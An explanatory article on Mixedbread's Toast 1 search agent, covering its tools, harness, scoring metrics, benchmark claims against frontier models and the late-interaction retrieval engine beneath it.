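# Toast 1, Mixedbread's search agent, and how it compares with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

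## What is Toast 1, and what does Mixedbread claim for it?

Toast 1 is a small language model that Mixedbread, a search company in San Francisco, trained to find evidence in collections of documents. It is a search agent, meaning that it issues searches, reads the results and searches again until it has the evidence needed to answer a question. Mixedbread released it on 13 August 2026 and compared it with two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mixedbread's *Introducing Toast 1* (2026) advertises search quality "matching or outperforming Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol" from a model that is "up to 10× cheaper and 12× faster".

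Quality is the vaguest part of that promise. Mixedbread names no benchmark in the sentence, and later in the same post it makes the weaker claim that Toast 1 is "in the same league as GPT-5.6 Sol". On cost, the words "up to" make ten times the best case. Later in the post Mixedbread gives a range of 7 to 11 times, counting only systems that searched about as well as Toast 1, so the best case there is slightly better than the headline. On speed, "up to" presumably applies to the figure of twelve times as well. Prime Intellect, which makes the software Mixedbread used to train the model, omits those words in *How Mixedbread Used Prime-RL to Beat Frontier Models in Deep Search* and calls Toast 1 "12x faster". Mixedbread reports a median latency of eight seconds for a standard run, while the frontier models took between 20 seconds and four minutes.

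Toast 1 can search on its own and return what it finds, or it can serve as a sub-agent, a model to which another model hands part of its task. In the first role, it is an alternative to GPT-5.6 Sol for the same work. In the second, it finds evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol uses to write the answer. Mixedbread published results for both roles, but a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

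### The company behind it

Aamir Shakir, the chief executive, co-founded Mixedbread in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Aamir Shakir*, a speaker profile from a developers' conference. His co-founder Julius Lipp was chief technology officer until he left his posts at the company in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *How we taught agents to use good retrieval*. In *About Us*, an early company page, the founders trace the idea to the corridors of Google. Mixedbread still describes itself on its job board as a small, seed-stage team.

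For its first two years, Mixedbread was best known for the models it gave away. Some were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine can then find the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Others were rerankers, which improve the order of the results from a first search. Mixedbread released its first three rerankers in February 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the embedding model mxbai-embed-large-v1 on 8 March under the same terms (*Open Source Strikes Bread*, 2024). A second generation of rerankers followed in March 2025, the larger of which has 1.5 billion parameters, according to Mixedbread. In *Retrieving the right context*, the company says its open models have been downloaded more than 50 million times.

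Mixedbread's business is a hosted service called Mixedbread Search, which opened as a public beta on 1 October 2025, according to *Mixedbread Blog*, Plushcap's index of the company's posts. Customers upload files of almost any kind into collections called stores, and the service parses and indexes the files and answers queries.

Mixedbread next added a feature called agentic search. The company's *Changelog* lists it without a date, between an integration from October 2025 and Wholembed v3, the retrieval model that Mixedbread's *Blog* dates to 12 March 2026. So Mixedbread was already selling a form of agentic search about five months or more before it released Toast 1 in August, and Toast 1 now runs that feature. By late July 2026, Mixedbread had then added exact pattern matching over stored text and retrieval by metadata, both of which Toast 1 now uses as tools. Toast 1 looks more like the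 last part of a search system the company had been building for most of a year than a new line of business.

### Why one search is often not enough

Prime Intellect gives the example of a salesperson who wants to catch up before meeting a customer. The meeting notes are in one program, the customer records in another, the invoices in several spreadsheets, and the rest in Slack messages.

Suppose the salesperson types "Is this customer likely to renew?" An ordinary search engine has split every document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units, and it returns the chunks closest to the query. It will probably find the meeting notes that mention renewal. It may well miss the spreadsheet row with two unpaid invoices, because that row lists an account number and an amount and doesn't mention renewal. It may also miss the Slack thread in which an engineer promised the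 customer a repair, because the engineers refer to the customer by a project name. A better first query can't fix this, because the salesperson would learn that name only by reading the meeting notes.

A search agent can read the notes, find the project name and search for it, while a separate query looks for the invoices. Mixedbread's *Agentic Search with Toast 1* recommends agentic search for questions that span several sources or periods, or that need precise terms the user did not think to type. For narrow lookups, Mixedbread recommends plain search, which is much faster. A plain search takes about 80 milliseconds, according to Mixedbread's *Make your agents work on your data*, whereas a typical Toast 1 run takes eight seconds, roughly a hundred times as long. Toast 1 is fast only compared with larger models that also search repeatedly. Mixedbread also acknowledges that an error at one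 step of an agentic search carries over into later steps.

Toast 1 returns a ranked list of chunks, in the same format as ordinary search results, which a person or a larger model can use to write the final answer. Toast 1 can do some of that work itself. In the sample run on retail and healthcare employment that accompanies Mixedbread's announcement, it attached a note to its ranking with the percentage changes already calculated. Developers can also ask it a question directly and get an answer in prose. But Mixedbread's main claim is about finding evidence, and a model that reasons badly can still reach a wrong answer from excellent chunks.

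### Tokens, harnesses and reasoning effort

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Searching consists almost entirely of reading. In the employment example, Toast 1 read 102,536 tokens and wrote 1,248 to return seven chunks. When a frontier model does its own searching, providers charge a much higher rate for that reading, and the passages also take up room in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at one time. Most of the economic case for Toast 1 is that a cheaper sub-agent does the reading and passes only the selected chunks to the frontier model.

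A model only produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to give it tools, run its tool calls and limit its turns. A strong model in a clumsy harness can lose to a weaker model in a good one, and the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model or the harness made the difference. For its main retrieval test, Mixedbread's *Quality Evals* has every system run a full search loop over the same index. This rules out differences in the index, but it does not show how well the loop suits a model that was not trained in it.

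Frontier models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. More reasoning uses more tokens and takes more time, so each setting of GPT-5.6 Sol is effectively a separate competitor. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists six settings from "none" to "max". Mixedbread tested four of them, the highest being "high", two levels below "max". It also stopped at "high" for Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports results at "xhigh" and "max" too. Mixedbread ran Toast 1 in two configurations. The default uses one run per query, and the fused configuration merges the rankings of three runs, which costs more and scores higher.

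### How the quality score works

To grade the rankings Mixedbread uses nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. The makers of a benchmark decide beforehand which items are relevant to each question. Every relevant item among the first ten then earns credit, and the credit shrinks the further down the list it stands:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to 10

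nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / ideal DCG@10

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the item at rank i. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for any other. The ideal DCG@10 is the same sum for the best possible ranking, with all the relevant items at the top. Dividing DCG@10 by the ideal gives every question a score from 0 to 1, however many relevant items it has.

Take a question with two relevant items, which the agent places at ranks 1 and 3. The item at rank 1 earns 1/log₂(2), or 1, and the item at rank 3 earns 1/log₂(4), or 0.5, for a sum of 1.5. A perfect ranking would have them at ranks 1 and 2, for a sum of 1 + 1/log₂(3), or 1.63. The score is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. Other placements of the same two items give very different scores:

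| Where the two relevant items appear | Sum | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Ranks 1 and 3 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Rank 1, the other missing | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, the ranking with both items at the bottom scores far below the one that lacks an item altogether. That makes sense for a person who skims the top of a results page. But a frontier model that receives ten chunks from a sub-agent will usually read all ten, so it would be better off with both items in ninth and tenth place than with only one in first. nDCG@10 is therefore a fair measure of Toast 1 as a search engine, but a rougher guide to how useful it is as an assistant to another model.

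### The two models in the comparison

Claude Opus 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol were both new in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol on 26 June as the flagship of a family of three, above the mid-priced Terra and the cheap Luna. General release followed on 9 July (Notebookcheck, 2026). Mixedbread therefore chose OpenAI's strongest available model for its comparison.

Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's second-best generally available model when Toast 1 came out, behind Claude Fable 5. It had been released about three weeks earlier, in late July. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) described it as close to Fable 5 on many tasks at half the price, and Anthropic similarly presented it as a model for daily use. Mixedbread's retrieval tables leave out Fable 5, so they don't show how Toast 1 compares with Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable 5 does appear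 in the announcement's test of finished answers.

The comparison is also dated, because Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* introduces a successor that costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. If the two Opus models were otherwise alike, that alone would reduce a tenfold price advantage to sixfold.

### How to get it, and whether the weights are public

Developers can call Toast 1 through Mixedbread's API. Mixedbread's *Models* lists a context window of 131,000 tokens, a maximum output of 4,000 tokens, and text-only input and output. Mixedbread copied the format of OpenAI's API, so a program written for OpenAI's models needs little more than a new address, key and model name to use Toast 1. Developers can connect Toast 1 to an existing search backend, the index and search engine that answer its queries, although Mixedbread says it performs best with Mixedbread Search. Since the release, Mixedbread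 has also begun running the whole harness on its own servers for customers who do not want to operate one.

Customers who already keep their files in Mixedbread's stores only need to add one option to an ordinary search request, and Toast 1 then does the searching.

The sub-agent version is meant for coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and edits software. Mixedbread's guide *OpenCode* explains how to add Toast 1 to OpenCode, one such program, as a sub-agent of another model. The sample configuration blocks Toast 1 from editing files or running shell commands, so it can investigate the code but not change it. The main model may send Toast 1 a question without being asked, but Mixedbread advises users to call Toast 1 by name if they want to be sure it is used.

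None of these routes lets users download Toast 1's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. The open-weight models that Mixedbread points to on Hugging Face, a public repository, are its earlier ones. The company has published the code of a harness for Toast 1, so outsiders can see how the tools work and rerun the tests by paying for API calls. Without the weights, they cannot run the model on their own machines or keep a copy of the August version to check whether later ones behave the same way.

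Closed weights also affect privacy. Prime Intellect criticizes frontier models because a company that searches with them exposes sensitive documents to the model's provider. A company that uses the hosted Toast 1 sends passages from those documents to Mixedbread instead. If GPT-5.6 Sol writes the answer, OpenAI still receives the chunks that Toast 1 selected, so OpenAI sees less of the documents, but Mixedbread now sees them too.

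## How does Toast 1 carry out a search?

Toast 1 searches in rounds. In each round, it reads what its searches have found so far, then either issues several more tool calls at once or submits its result. The harness adds the results of those calls to the model's context for the next round.

Some of the tools and limits depend on whether Mixedbread's hosted service runs this loop or a developer's own harness does.

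### From the question to the ranking

The service first runs the user's question word for word as an ordinary search, before Toast 1 writes any queries of its own. At the same time, it looks up the store's metadata, the labels attached to each file, such as its year or type. Mixedbread runs the question unchanged so that results for the exact wording stay among the candidates even if the agent later searches for something else. Hanna Lichtenberg, who leads agentic search at the company, gave another reason in the talk that AI Engineer published. She said the first results show the agent what wording the documents use, which helps it decide where to look next. In the salesperson's case, the first search might find the meeting notes, which contain the engineers' name for the project.

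Toast 1 can then issue up to eight calls in parallel, so the searching takes only as long as the slowest call. Searches on related questions often find the same passages, so the harness removes duplicates and returns a short reference in place of any chunk that Toast 1 has already seen. Mixedbread's *Build Your Own Harness* says that if a call fails, for example because of a badly formatted date, the harness should return the error as an ordinary result. The company trained Toast 1 to correct such calls and try again in the next round.

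When Toast 1 has enough evidence, it submits the chunks it considers relevant, with a score for each and a short explanation of their order. Customers can ask for a fixed number of chunks and set a minimum score, which the service applies last. In Mixedbread's example, a customer asks for five chunks about a company's revenue, headcount and churn from 2020 to 2025. The initial search finds six chunks, and three parallel calls raise the total to eleven. In the next round, the agent drops three chunks and finds three more. It then submits five, but one falls below the minimum score, so the customer gets four.

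The hosted service allows three rounds, including one for the final ranking. That leaves two rounds of searching after the initial search, or at most 16 calls. Mixedbread's open harness defaults to four turns, but the company treats this as a soft recommendation because Toast 1 can run for eight, twelve or more.

Extra turns hardly matter for some questions. To compare six years, the agent can write all six queries at once and run them in parallel. But parallel calls don't help when each clue depends on the one before it. Suppose the meeting notes give the project name, a Slack thread under that name mentions a repair ticket, and the ticket refers to a supplier's email with the delivery date. The first search can find the notes, the second the thread, and the third the ticket. The hosted agent then has to rank its chunks without having seen the email. A developer with a separate harness could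 allow another turn and wait a little longer.

### What each tool is for

A search by meaning can find a passage that expresses the same idea in other words, but it works poorly for finding an invoice number or the largest of 500 contracts. Toast 1 therefore has several tools. Mixedbread's *Hosted Tools* lists most of them, along with their limits. The guide is for developers who want Mixedbread's servers to run the tools and Toast 1 to answer in prose.

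| Tool | What it does | Limit per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| search_corpus | Searches by meaning and returns passages | 5 chunks of about 2,000 tokens |
| overview_search | Returns short summaries, to show what the collection holds | 50 chunks |
| grep | Finds exact text or a pattern | 10 chunks, with about 100 tokens around each match |
| filter_chunks | Lists chunks by their metadata and can sort them by a number | 10 chunks by default, 30 at most |
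| inspect_metadata | Shows which metadata fields exist, with sample values | 8 values per field |
| get_chunks | Reopens chunks from earlier results at greater length | 20 chunks of about 8,000 tokens |
| prune_context | Removes chunks from the model's context | |
| submit_ranking | Ends the run with a ranked list | |

The limit for overview_search comes from Lichtenberg's talk, which described an earlier version of the agent. The hosted list doesn't include the tool, although Toast 1 used it in the run that Mixedbread published with the announcement. The tool lets the agent scan many results using little context, because 50 summaries may take less room than a handful of full passages. The agent can then use search_corpus to read the promising results.

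Toast 1 writes whole questions for search_corpus and regular expressions for grep. A regular expression is a pattern that can match several spellings or numbers at once. The harness checks the pattern against the full stored text, including text that software has recognised in images, but returns only the words around each match.

With filter_chunks, the agent selects chunks by conditions on their metadata, without a search query, and can sort them numerically, for example by price. It could find the largest contract this way if someone had stored the contract values as metadata. It can check that beforehand with inspect_metadata, which samples 100 chunks and lists the sortable fields.

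search_corpus cuts off long chunks, so Toast 1 sometimes needs get_chunks to read the rest. Mixedbread usually splits a PDF into one chunk per page, according to its *Concepts*. An ordinary page of prose fits within 2,000 tokens, but a page with a dense financial table may not.

### Making room in the context

Even with these limits, retrieved text can fill Toast 1's context window of 131,072 tokens. Eight full searches return 80,000 tokens, and a single get_chunks call at its maximum would return 160,000. Most chunks are shorter than the maximum, but a long run still needs a way to free up space.

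Many agents free up space in their context by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Toast 1 instead uses prune_context to delete the chunks it considers irrelevant and keeps the others word for word. Mixedbread recommends pruning to developers partly because it has optimised its servers for it. Pruning also suits the task because Toast 1 has to return original chunks, and a summary could make a figure less precise or lose the identifier that the agent needs for its ranking.

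However, the agent can't easily undo a deletion. If it asks get_chunks for a chunk it has deleted, it gets an error. Later searches probably won't bring the text back either, because when Mixedbread removes duplicates, it groups deleted chunks with those the agent has already seen. This can matter when, for example, a Slack thread looks irrelevant in the first round, before the agent knows the project name, but turns out to be essential in the second.

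The hosted agentic search has pruning built in, but developers who use the hosted tools have to switch it on. Each use counts towards their tool-call limit.

### How a run ends

Mixedbread trained Toast 1 to finish in three ways:

- **A ranking alone.** The agent calls submit_ranking and writes no answer. This is the default in Mixedbread's harness.
- **A ranking with an answer.** The developer adds an answer field to submit_ranking, so the evidence and the conclusion arrive together. Mixedbread's suggested wording tells the model to give its best answer even when uncertain, and to say so if the evidence is insufficient.
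- **An answer in prose.** The developer leaves out submit_ranking. Toast 1 then ends the run by writing an ordinary reply without any tool calls.

Mixedbread recommends using Toast 1 instead of GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, or Claude Haiku or Sonnet, to look things up and answer questions from documents. These are the smaller models in their families, so the comparison is more modest than the announcement's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

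With the hosted tools, prose answers can include citations, and the server drops any citation to a chunk that no tool returned. This removes invented sources, but it doesn't catch a real source that fails to support the sentence citing it.

Toast 1 may also run out of budget before it finishes searching. In agentic search, the service then forces a final ranking, so the customer always gets a list. The list has the same format whether or not the agent ran out of budget, and only the log shows how many rounds it used.

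By default, the hosted tools limit the number of calls to 16 instead of limiting rounds. When a run reaches that limit or fills the context window, the model receives a message to stop searching and answer from the evidence it has. If the model still doesn't answer or call one of the developer's own functions, Mixedbread marks the run as incomplete and returns whatever text the model has produced. The company recommends that developers who write their own harness send the model a similar message.

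### A search in 5.33 seconds

Mixedbread's announcement includes a log of how long each stage of one search took. The user had asked how the employment rate in retail had changed compared with healthcare.

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Initial search and metadata lookup | 0.16 s |
| "Thinking" | 0.99 s |
| Five parallel calls | 0.45 s |
| "Thinking" | 1.50 s |
| Five parallel calls | 0.18 s |
| "Thinking" | 2.01 s |
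| Submission of the ranking | 0.00 s |

The store had no metadata, and the initial search found five chunks about changing skills, which didn't answer the question. Toast 1 then ran three searches with differently worded questions, a grep for phrases that combine employment with either sector, and an overview search that returned 25 chunks. Each of the three searches returned five new chunks after skipping two to 14 duplicates. The search tool apparently replaces duplicates by continuing down its results until it has five chunks that the agent has not seen.

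Toast 1's next grep searched for four of the 2016 figures by number, so it had already found at least that year's figures. It used the second round of calls mostly to check and complete what it had found. It reopened five chunks, ran three narrower searches and looked for the figures elsewhere in the collection.

Toast 1 finally submitted seven chunks. In the note attached to the ranking, it calculated that healthcare employment rose by 22.6 per cent in the United States between 2000 and 2016 (from 16.4 to 20.1 million full-time equivalents) and by 26.5 per cent in Western Europe. Retail employment rose by 6.4 per cent in the United States and fell by 7.6 per cent in Western Europe.

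The arithmetic is right, but the user asked about the employment rate and the note compares numbers of jobs. American retail employment is also described in the log as "essentially flat" shortly before the 6.4 per cent rise is reported. A person or larger model relying on the note would have to detect both problems.

In its last "thinking" entry, Toast 1 writes that the evidence now fully supports the comparison. That may be why it stopped, but if Mixedbread used the hosted budget of three rounds, Toast 1 had to submit its ranking then anyway.

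Mixedbread describes the run as 16 tool calls in three rounds, but only 12 of the 16 steps in the log are searches or lookups. One is the submission, and the other three are labelled "thinking". Those three took 4.5 seconds, or 84 per cent of the total, while the user waited less than 0.8 seconds for all the searches and lookups. To finish much sooner, Toast 1 would therefore have to write less, write faster or take fewer turns. Parallel calls reduce the number of turns, because the model writes five queries in one turn and reads all the results together in the next.

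Toast 1 probably read far fewer different tokens in the employment search than the 102,536 input tokens in the log's total. In a sample log in Mixedbread's *List Events*, a run's total is the sum of what the model read in each turn. Each turn normally includes the earlier conversation, so the same passage can count several times. Toast 1 was therefore not as close to its context limit as a reader might assume from the total.

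### What "thinking" means in the log

Mixedbread trained Toast 1 to run without thinking, meaning the separate reasoning that the effort setting controls in GPT-5.6 Sol, and offers no version with thinking switched on. It disables thinking in the chat template, the fixed format that software puts a conversation into before the model reads it. Developers always see a count of zero reasoning tokens. The 4.5 seconds therefore can't be hidden reasoning of that kind.

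"Thinking" is probably a display name for any turn in which the model generates text. Mixedbread's *Search Chunks* uses "tool call" for every "retrieval, metadata, or generation step", which explains how a log with 12 lookups can have 16 tool calls. In the sample log from *List Events*, steps named "generation" appear between the searches, where the employment log has "thinking". Mixedbread's *Trace Export* also lists model turns and retrieval calls as separate types of entry in exported logs.

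The timings support this reading. Submitting the ranking took no measurable time, even though Toast 1 had to write seven chunk identifiers and a paragraph of calculations, so it must have written them during the two seconds of "thinking" just before. The earlier "thinking" steps must also include the time spent writing queries.

Toast 1 may still write out some of its reasoning. Each "thinking" step in the log has a few sentences on what the agent has found, what is missing and what it will look for next. Mixedbread may have written or edited these for readers, as it seems to have done with some of the log's other descriptions. But Lichtenberg said the harness requires the agent to state what evidence it needs before it writes a query, and a model following this instruction would produce notes much like these.

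If Toast 1 writes the notes itself, they are ordinary output that takes time to generate. They can also improve the queries that follow, because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. The notes are short, since the whole run produced only 1,248 tokens, including the queries and the final ranking. A frontier model at high reasoning effort can write many times that before its first search, so disabling thinking probably saves a good deal of time even if Toast 1 writes a few notes.

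### Merging three runs

Two runs of Toast 1 on the same question can produce different results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Mixedbread recommends settings that keep some of this randomness. One run may phrase a query in a way that finds a passage the other misses.

The fused configuration takes advantage of this. To merge its three rankings, Mixedbread uses a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each chunk points for its place in every ranking:

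RRF score = Σ 1 / (k + rank), summed over the rankings that include the chunk

The constant k is usually 60, the value that Atlas (2026), a survey of search methods, recommends. Suppose that the first run returns chunks A, B and C in that order, the second returns B, C and D, and the third returns C, B and D. With k at 60, the merged ranking is:

| Chunk | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 | Rank in run 3 | Sum | Score |
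| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/61 + 1/62 | 0.0487 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.0484 |
| D | absent | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |
| A | 1 | absent | absent | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

Chunk A came first in one run but finishes last overall, behind a chunk that never ranked above third, because the constant k is large. With k at 60, first place is worth only about 15 per cent more than tenth, whereas appearing in a second ranking roughly doubles a chunk's score. If k were zero, A would finish ahead of D, with a score of 1 against 0.67.

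The formula doesn't use the relevance scores that Toast 1 gives its chunks, which is sensible if the scores aren't quite comparable between runs.

Fusion is good at ranking irrelevant chunks low, because one that slips into a single run will seldom appear in the other two. It works less well when only one run finds something important. If a single run turns up the salesperson's project name and uses it to find a Slack thread, that thread will rank below passages that all three runs found, even if it matters most.

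Merging does not always improve a ranking. In a test on ai-field-notes, a personal site, merging a semantic search with a weaker keyword search lowered recall (the share of relevant items found) within the first five results from 92.1 to 88.4 per cent, because the keyword search brought in too many poor results. Toast 1 should be less exposed to this problem, since its three rankings come from the same model and should be about equally good.

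On one of Mixedbread's benchmarks, fusion raised the median latency from eight seconds to ten. Its three runs evidently happen in parallel, since running them one after another would have taken about 24 seconds. The extra two seconds are probably spent waiting for the slowest run.

### When plain search is the better choice

Agentic search is slower and more expensive than plain search, so Mixedbread recommends it only when quality matters more than latency. If the salesperson wants to know when a customer's contract ends, and the date is in a file called "contract", an agent has little to do.

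Users can sometimes improve a disappointing plain search without switching to agentic search. According to Mixedbread's *Search*, they can restrict the search to certain files or metadata, have another model rewrite the query, or apply a reranker to the results. Rewriting and reranking take some extra time, but neither requires several rounds of searching. Agentic search ignores the rewriting and reranking settings because Toast 1 takes over those jobs.

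Developers can also use some of the agent's tools without the agent. Mixedbread offers grep as a separate service, which is enough to find an invoice when its number is already known. Mixedbread's *List Store Chunks* describes another service that does what filter_chunks does, so a program that always retrieves the ten largest contracts can call it directly.

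## Why does the search engine underneath matter?

Toast 1 can read only what the search backend returns. If the spreadsheet row with the unpaid invoices ranks 200th and the agent sees only the top five results, it has to write a better query or do without the row. How often that happens depends largely on how the backend compares a query with a passage.

### From matching words to matching tokens

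BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, looks for the query's own words in each passage:

BM25 score = Σ IDF · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L)), summed over the words in the query

Here f is how often the word appears in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. IDF is larger for rarer words, so an invoice number counts for far more than "the". The constant k₁ limits how much repetition raises the score, and b sets the penalty for long passages. With k₁ at 0.9 and a passage of average length, a word that appears ten times adds only 1.74 times as much to the score as a word that appears once. BM25 is very good at finding invoice 4471, but it fails when the user types "unpaid" and the spreadsheet has "overdue".

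Single-vector search solves that problem with an embedding model, which turns the whole query into one list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same for each passage. "Unpaid" and "overdue" get similar vectors. But a page with forty invoices also becomes a single vector, and the details of the one overdue row can be lost. *PyLate* (Chaffin and Sourty, 2025) attributes poor results on unfamiliar subjects, long texts and questions that need reasoning to this compression.

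Late interaction keeps a separate vector for every token of the query and of the passage. For each query token, the engine finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up those highest similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

In this formula, qᵢ is the vector of query token i, dⱼ is the vector of passage token j, and the dot stands for their similarity. Take the query "unpaid invoice" and the passage "invoice 4471 overdue", with similarities invented for the example and each word treated as one token:

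| Query token | invoice | 4471 | overdue | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unpaid | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| invoice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The passage scores 0.8 + 0.9, or 1.7. A second passage, "invoice template attached", scores 1.2, because the best match for "invoice" is again 0.9 but the best match for "unpaid" is only 0.3. BM25 would give the two passages the same score, because each has three words and contains "invoice" once.

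Real scores can be much closer together. In an example from *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, a late-interaction model scores two sentences against the query "What is the capital of France?" The sentence about Paris scores 9.11 and the one about Berlin scores 8.88. The query has ten vectors, and most of them match both sentences about equally well, so the right answer scores only slightly higher.

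### Which method works best for agents?

Two groups of researchers tested how much the search engine matters on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Their results seem at first to disagree. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the paper that introduced the benchmark (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly with BM25 keyword search and 70.1 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a large single-vector model.

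In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) split the same documents into passages of at most 250 words and gave the search tool to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model now did best with BM25, answering 57.2 per cent of questions correctly. It reached 52.1 per cent with ColBERTv2, an older late-interaction model, and only 41.7 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

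Much of the difference comes from document length. When gpt-oss-20b searched whole documents with the BM25 settings that Chen and colleagues used, it answered 25.9 per cent of the questions correctly. Those settings penalise long documents too little. With better settings, accuracy rose to 50.6 per cent, although Meng and colleagues warn that they chose these on the test questions. Qwen3-Embed-8B also did slightly better on whole documents than on passages, probably because its makers trained it on long texts. BM25 is therefore stronger than it often looks. Late interaction beat much larger single-vector models on both whole documents and passages.

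A reranker helped even more. When a three-billion-parameter reranker reordered BM25's top 50 passages, gpt-oss-20b scored 68.9 per cent, almost as high as GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embed-8B. Better search therefore made up for most of the difference between a small open model and a frontier model of 2025.

### Wholembed v3

Mixedbread Search uses Wholembed v3, a late-interaction model that the company released in March 2026. This single model handles text, images, audio and video in hundreds of languages, so a typed question can find a chart in a scanned PDF. The model adjusts the number of vectors for each input. A photograph of a cat may need only a few, while a dense slide deck may need thousands.

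Mixedbread's release post, *Beyond the Limit*, compares Wholembed v3 with BM25 and several single-vector models on two benchmarks. LIMIT measures recall on documents full of small, record-like facts. For BrowseComp-Plus, Mixedbread gave each search engine to the same agent, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and counted correct answers.

| Search method | LIMIT, recall in first 100 results | BrowseComp-Plus, correct answers |
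| --- | --- | --- |
| Wholembed v3 | 98.00% | 64.82% |
| BM25 | 93.60% | 53.1% |
| Voyage 4 Large | 8.95% | 61.6% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 6.90% | 58.6% |
| Cohere Embed 4 | 5.70% | 57.1% |

The best single-vector model finds fewer than one in ten of the relevant documents on LIMIT, but it is only three points behind Wholembed v3 on BrowseComp-Plus. An agent can search again when a query fails, and web pages have more surrounding context than lists of facts. The benefit of late interaction depends heavily on the documents. A company whose files are mostly customer records should gain a lot from late interaction compared with single-vector search, but less compared with BM25.

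Mixedbread didn't test any version of the model on either benchmark until it was preparing the release, so it probably didn't tune the model to them. However, its post doesn't give the settings for BM25, and the results of Meng and colleagues suggest that these could account for several of the 12 points between BM25 and Wholembed v3. Gemini Embedding 2 also scored higher than the new model on a general test of video search.

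### What late interaction costs

Comparing every token takes a lot of computation. Mixedbread (2026) gives the example of a query with 16 vectors and a document with 256. A single-vector engine makes one comparison for that document, while late interaction makes 16 × 256, or 4,096. Searching a million such documents with late interaction would take about four billion comparisons.

Mixedbread Search works in two stages to avoid scoring every passage in full. An approximate search, which takes less computation, first narrows the collection to about a thousand candidates. The engine then calculates the full late-interaction score only for those, in less than three milliseconds. If the first stage misses a relevant passage, the second can't recover it.

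Mixedbread's search log format also has a field that labels each result "dense", "sparse" or "both", depending on how the first stage found it. Sparse methods usually match words, as BM25 does. Mixedbread Search therefore probably combines late interaction with some form of keyword search, in which case its performance doesn't reflect late interaction alone.

The other drawback is storage. Mixedbread's *Asymmetric Quantization*, a post from June 2026, compares a single vector of 3,072 numbers, which takes up 12 KiB, with a document that needs 786 vectors of 128 numbers each. Uncompressed, the document's vectors take up 393 KiB, about 33 times as much. *CrossQ*, a research paper on compressing multi-vector indexes, also describes them as expensive to run at large scale.

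Mixedbread solves this by storing only whether each number in a document's vectors is positive or negative. That takes one bit per number instead of 32 and brings the document back down to about 12 KiB. On the company's internal benchmarks, nDCG@10 fell only from 0.903 to 0.897. Queries keep eight bits per number, since the engine doesn't store them and would save almost nothing by shrinking them further. When Mixedbread reduced the queries to one bit per number as well, the score dropped to 0.831.

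### Giving a model the documents

One way to measure how much search matters is to compare a model's score when it is given the right documents with its score when it has to find them. Aamir Shakir reported such a comparison in a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent scored 93 per cent with the right documents and nine points lower when it had to search with the default tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about US Treasury Bulletins, it scored 64 per cent with the right documents and eight points lower when it had to search.

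Shakir said that GPT-5 with Mixedbread Search came within three points of the 93 per cent, which would close about two-thirds of the nine-point gap. Better search closed almost all of the gap on OfficeQA Pro.

The company had published more precise figures in March, in Mixedbread's *Closing the Oracle Gap for Your Agents*:

| Benchmark | Documents given | Mixedbread Search | Comparison system | Share of gap closed |
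| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeQA Pro | 65.41% | 64.42% | 56.39% (Codex's default tools) | 89% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 93.5% | 90.48% | 87.59% (Reason-ModernColBERT) | 49% |

These figures differ from those in the talk by more than rounding. On OfficeQA Pro, the gap between the scores with given documents and with found documents is nine points, but Shakir said eight. His figures of 64 per cent and eight points fit the score of Codex *with Mixedbread Search* and its lead over the default tools, so he may have quoted those by mistake.

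The post has no BrowseComp-Plus run with Codex's default tools. The comparison system there is Reason-ModernColBERT, another late-interaction model, and the gap is six points. Nothing in the post supports the nine-point drop Shakir gave for this benchmark.

The 93.5 per cent comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave the documents to GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode. Mixedbread compares it with GPT-5's score when searching, but GPT-5 might well have scored higher than GPT-4.1 if given the right documents. Human annotators confirmed that the documents also contain enough to answer the questions GPT-4.1 missed, so a perfect score is possible. The gap between GPT-5's score when searching and its score with the right documents may therefore be larger than three points.

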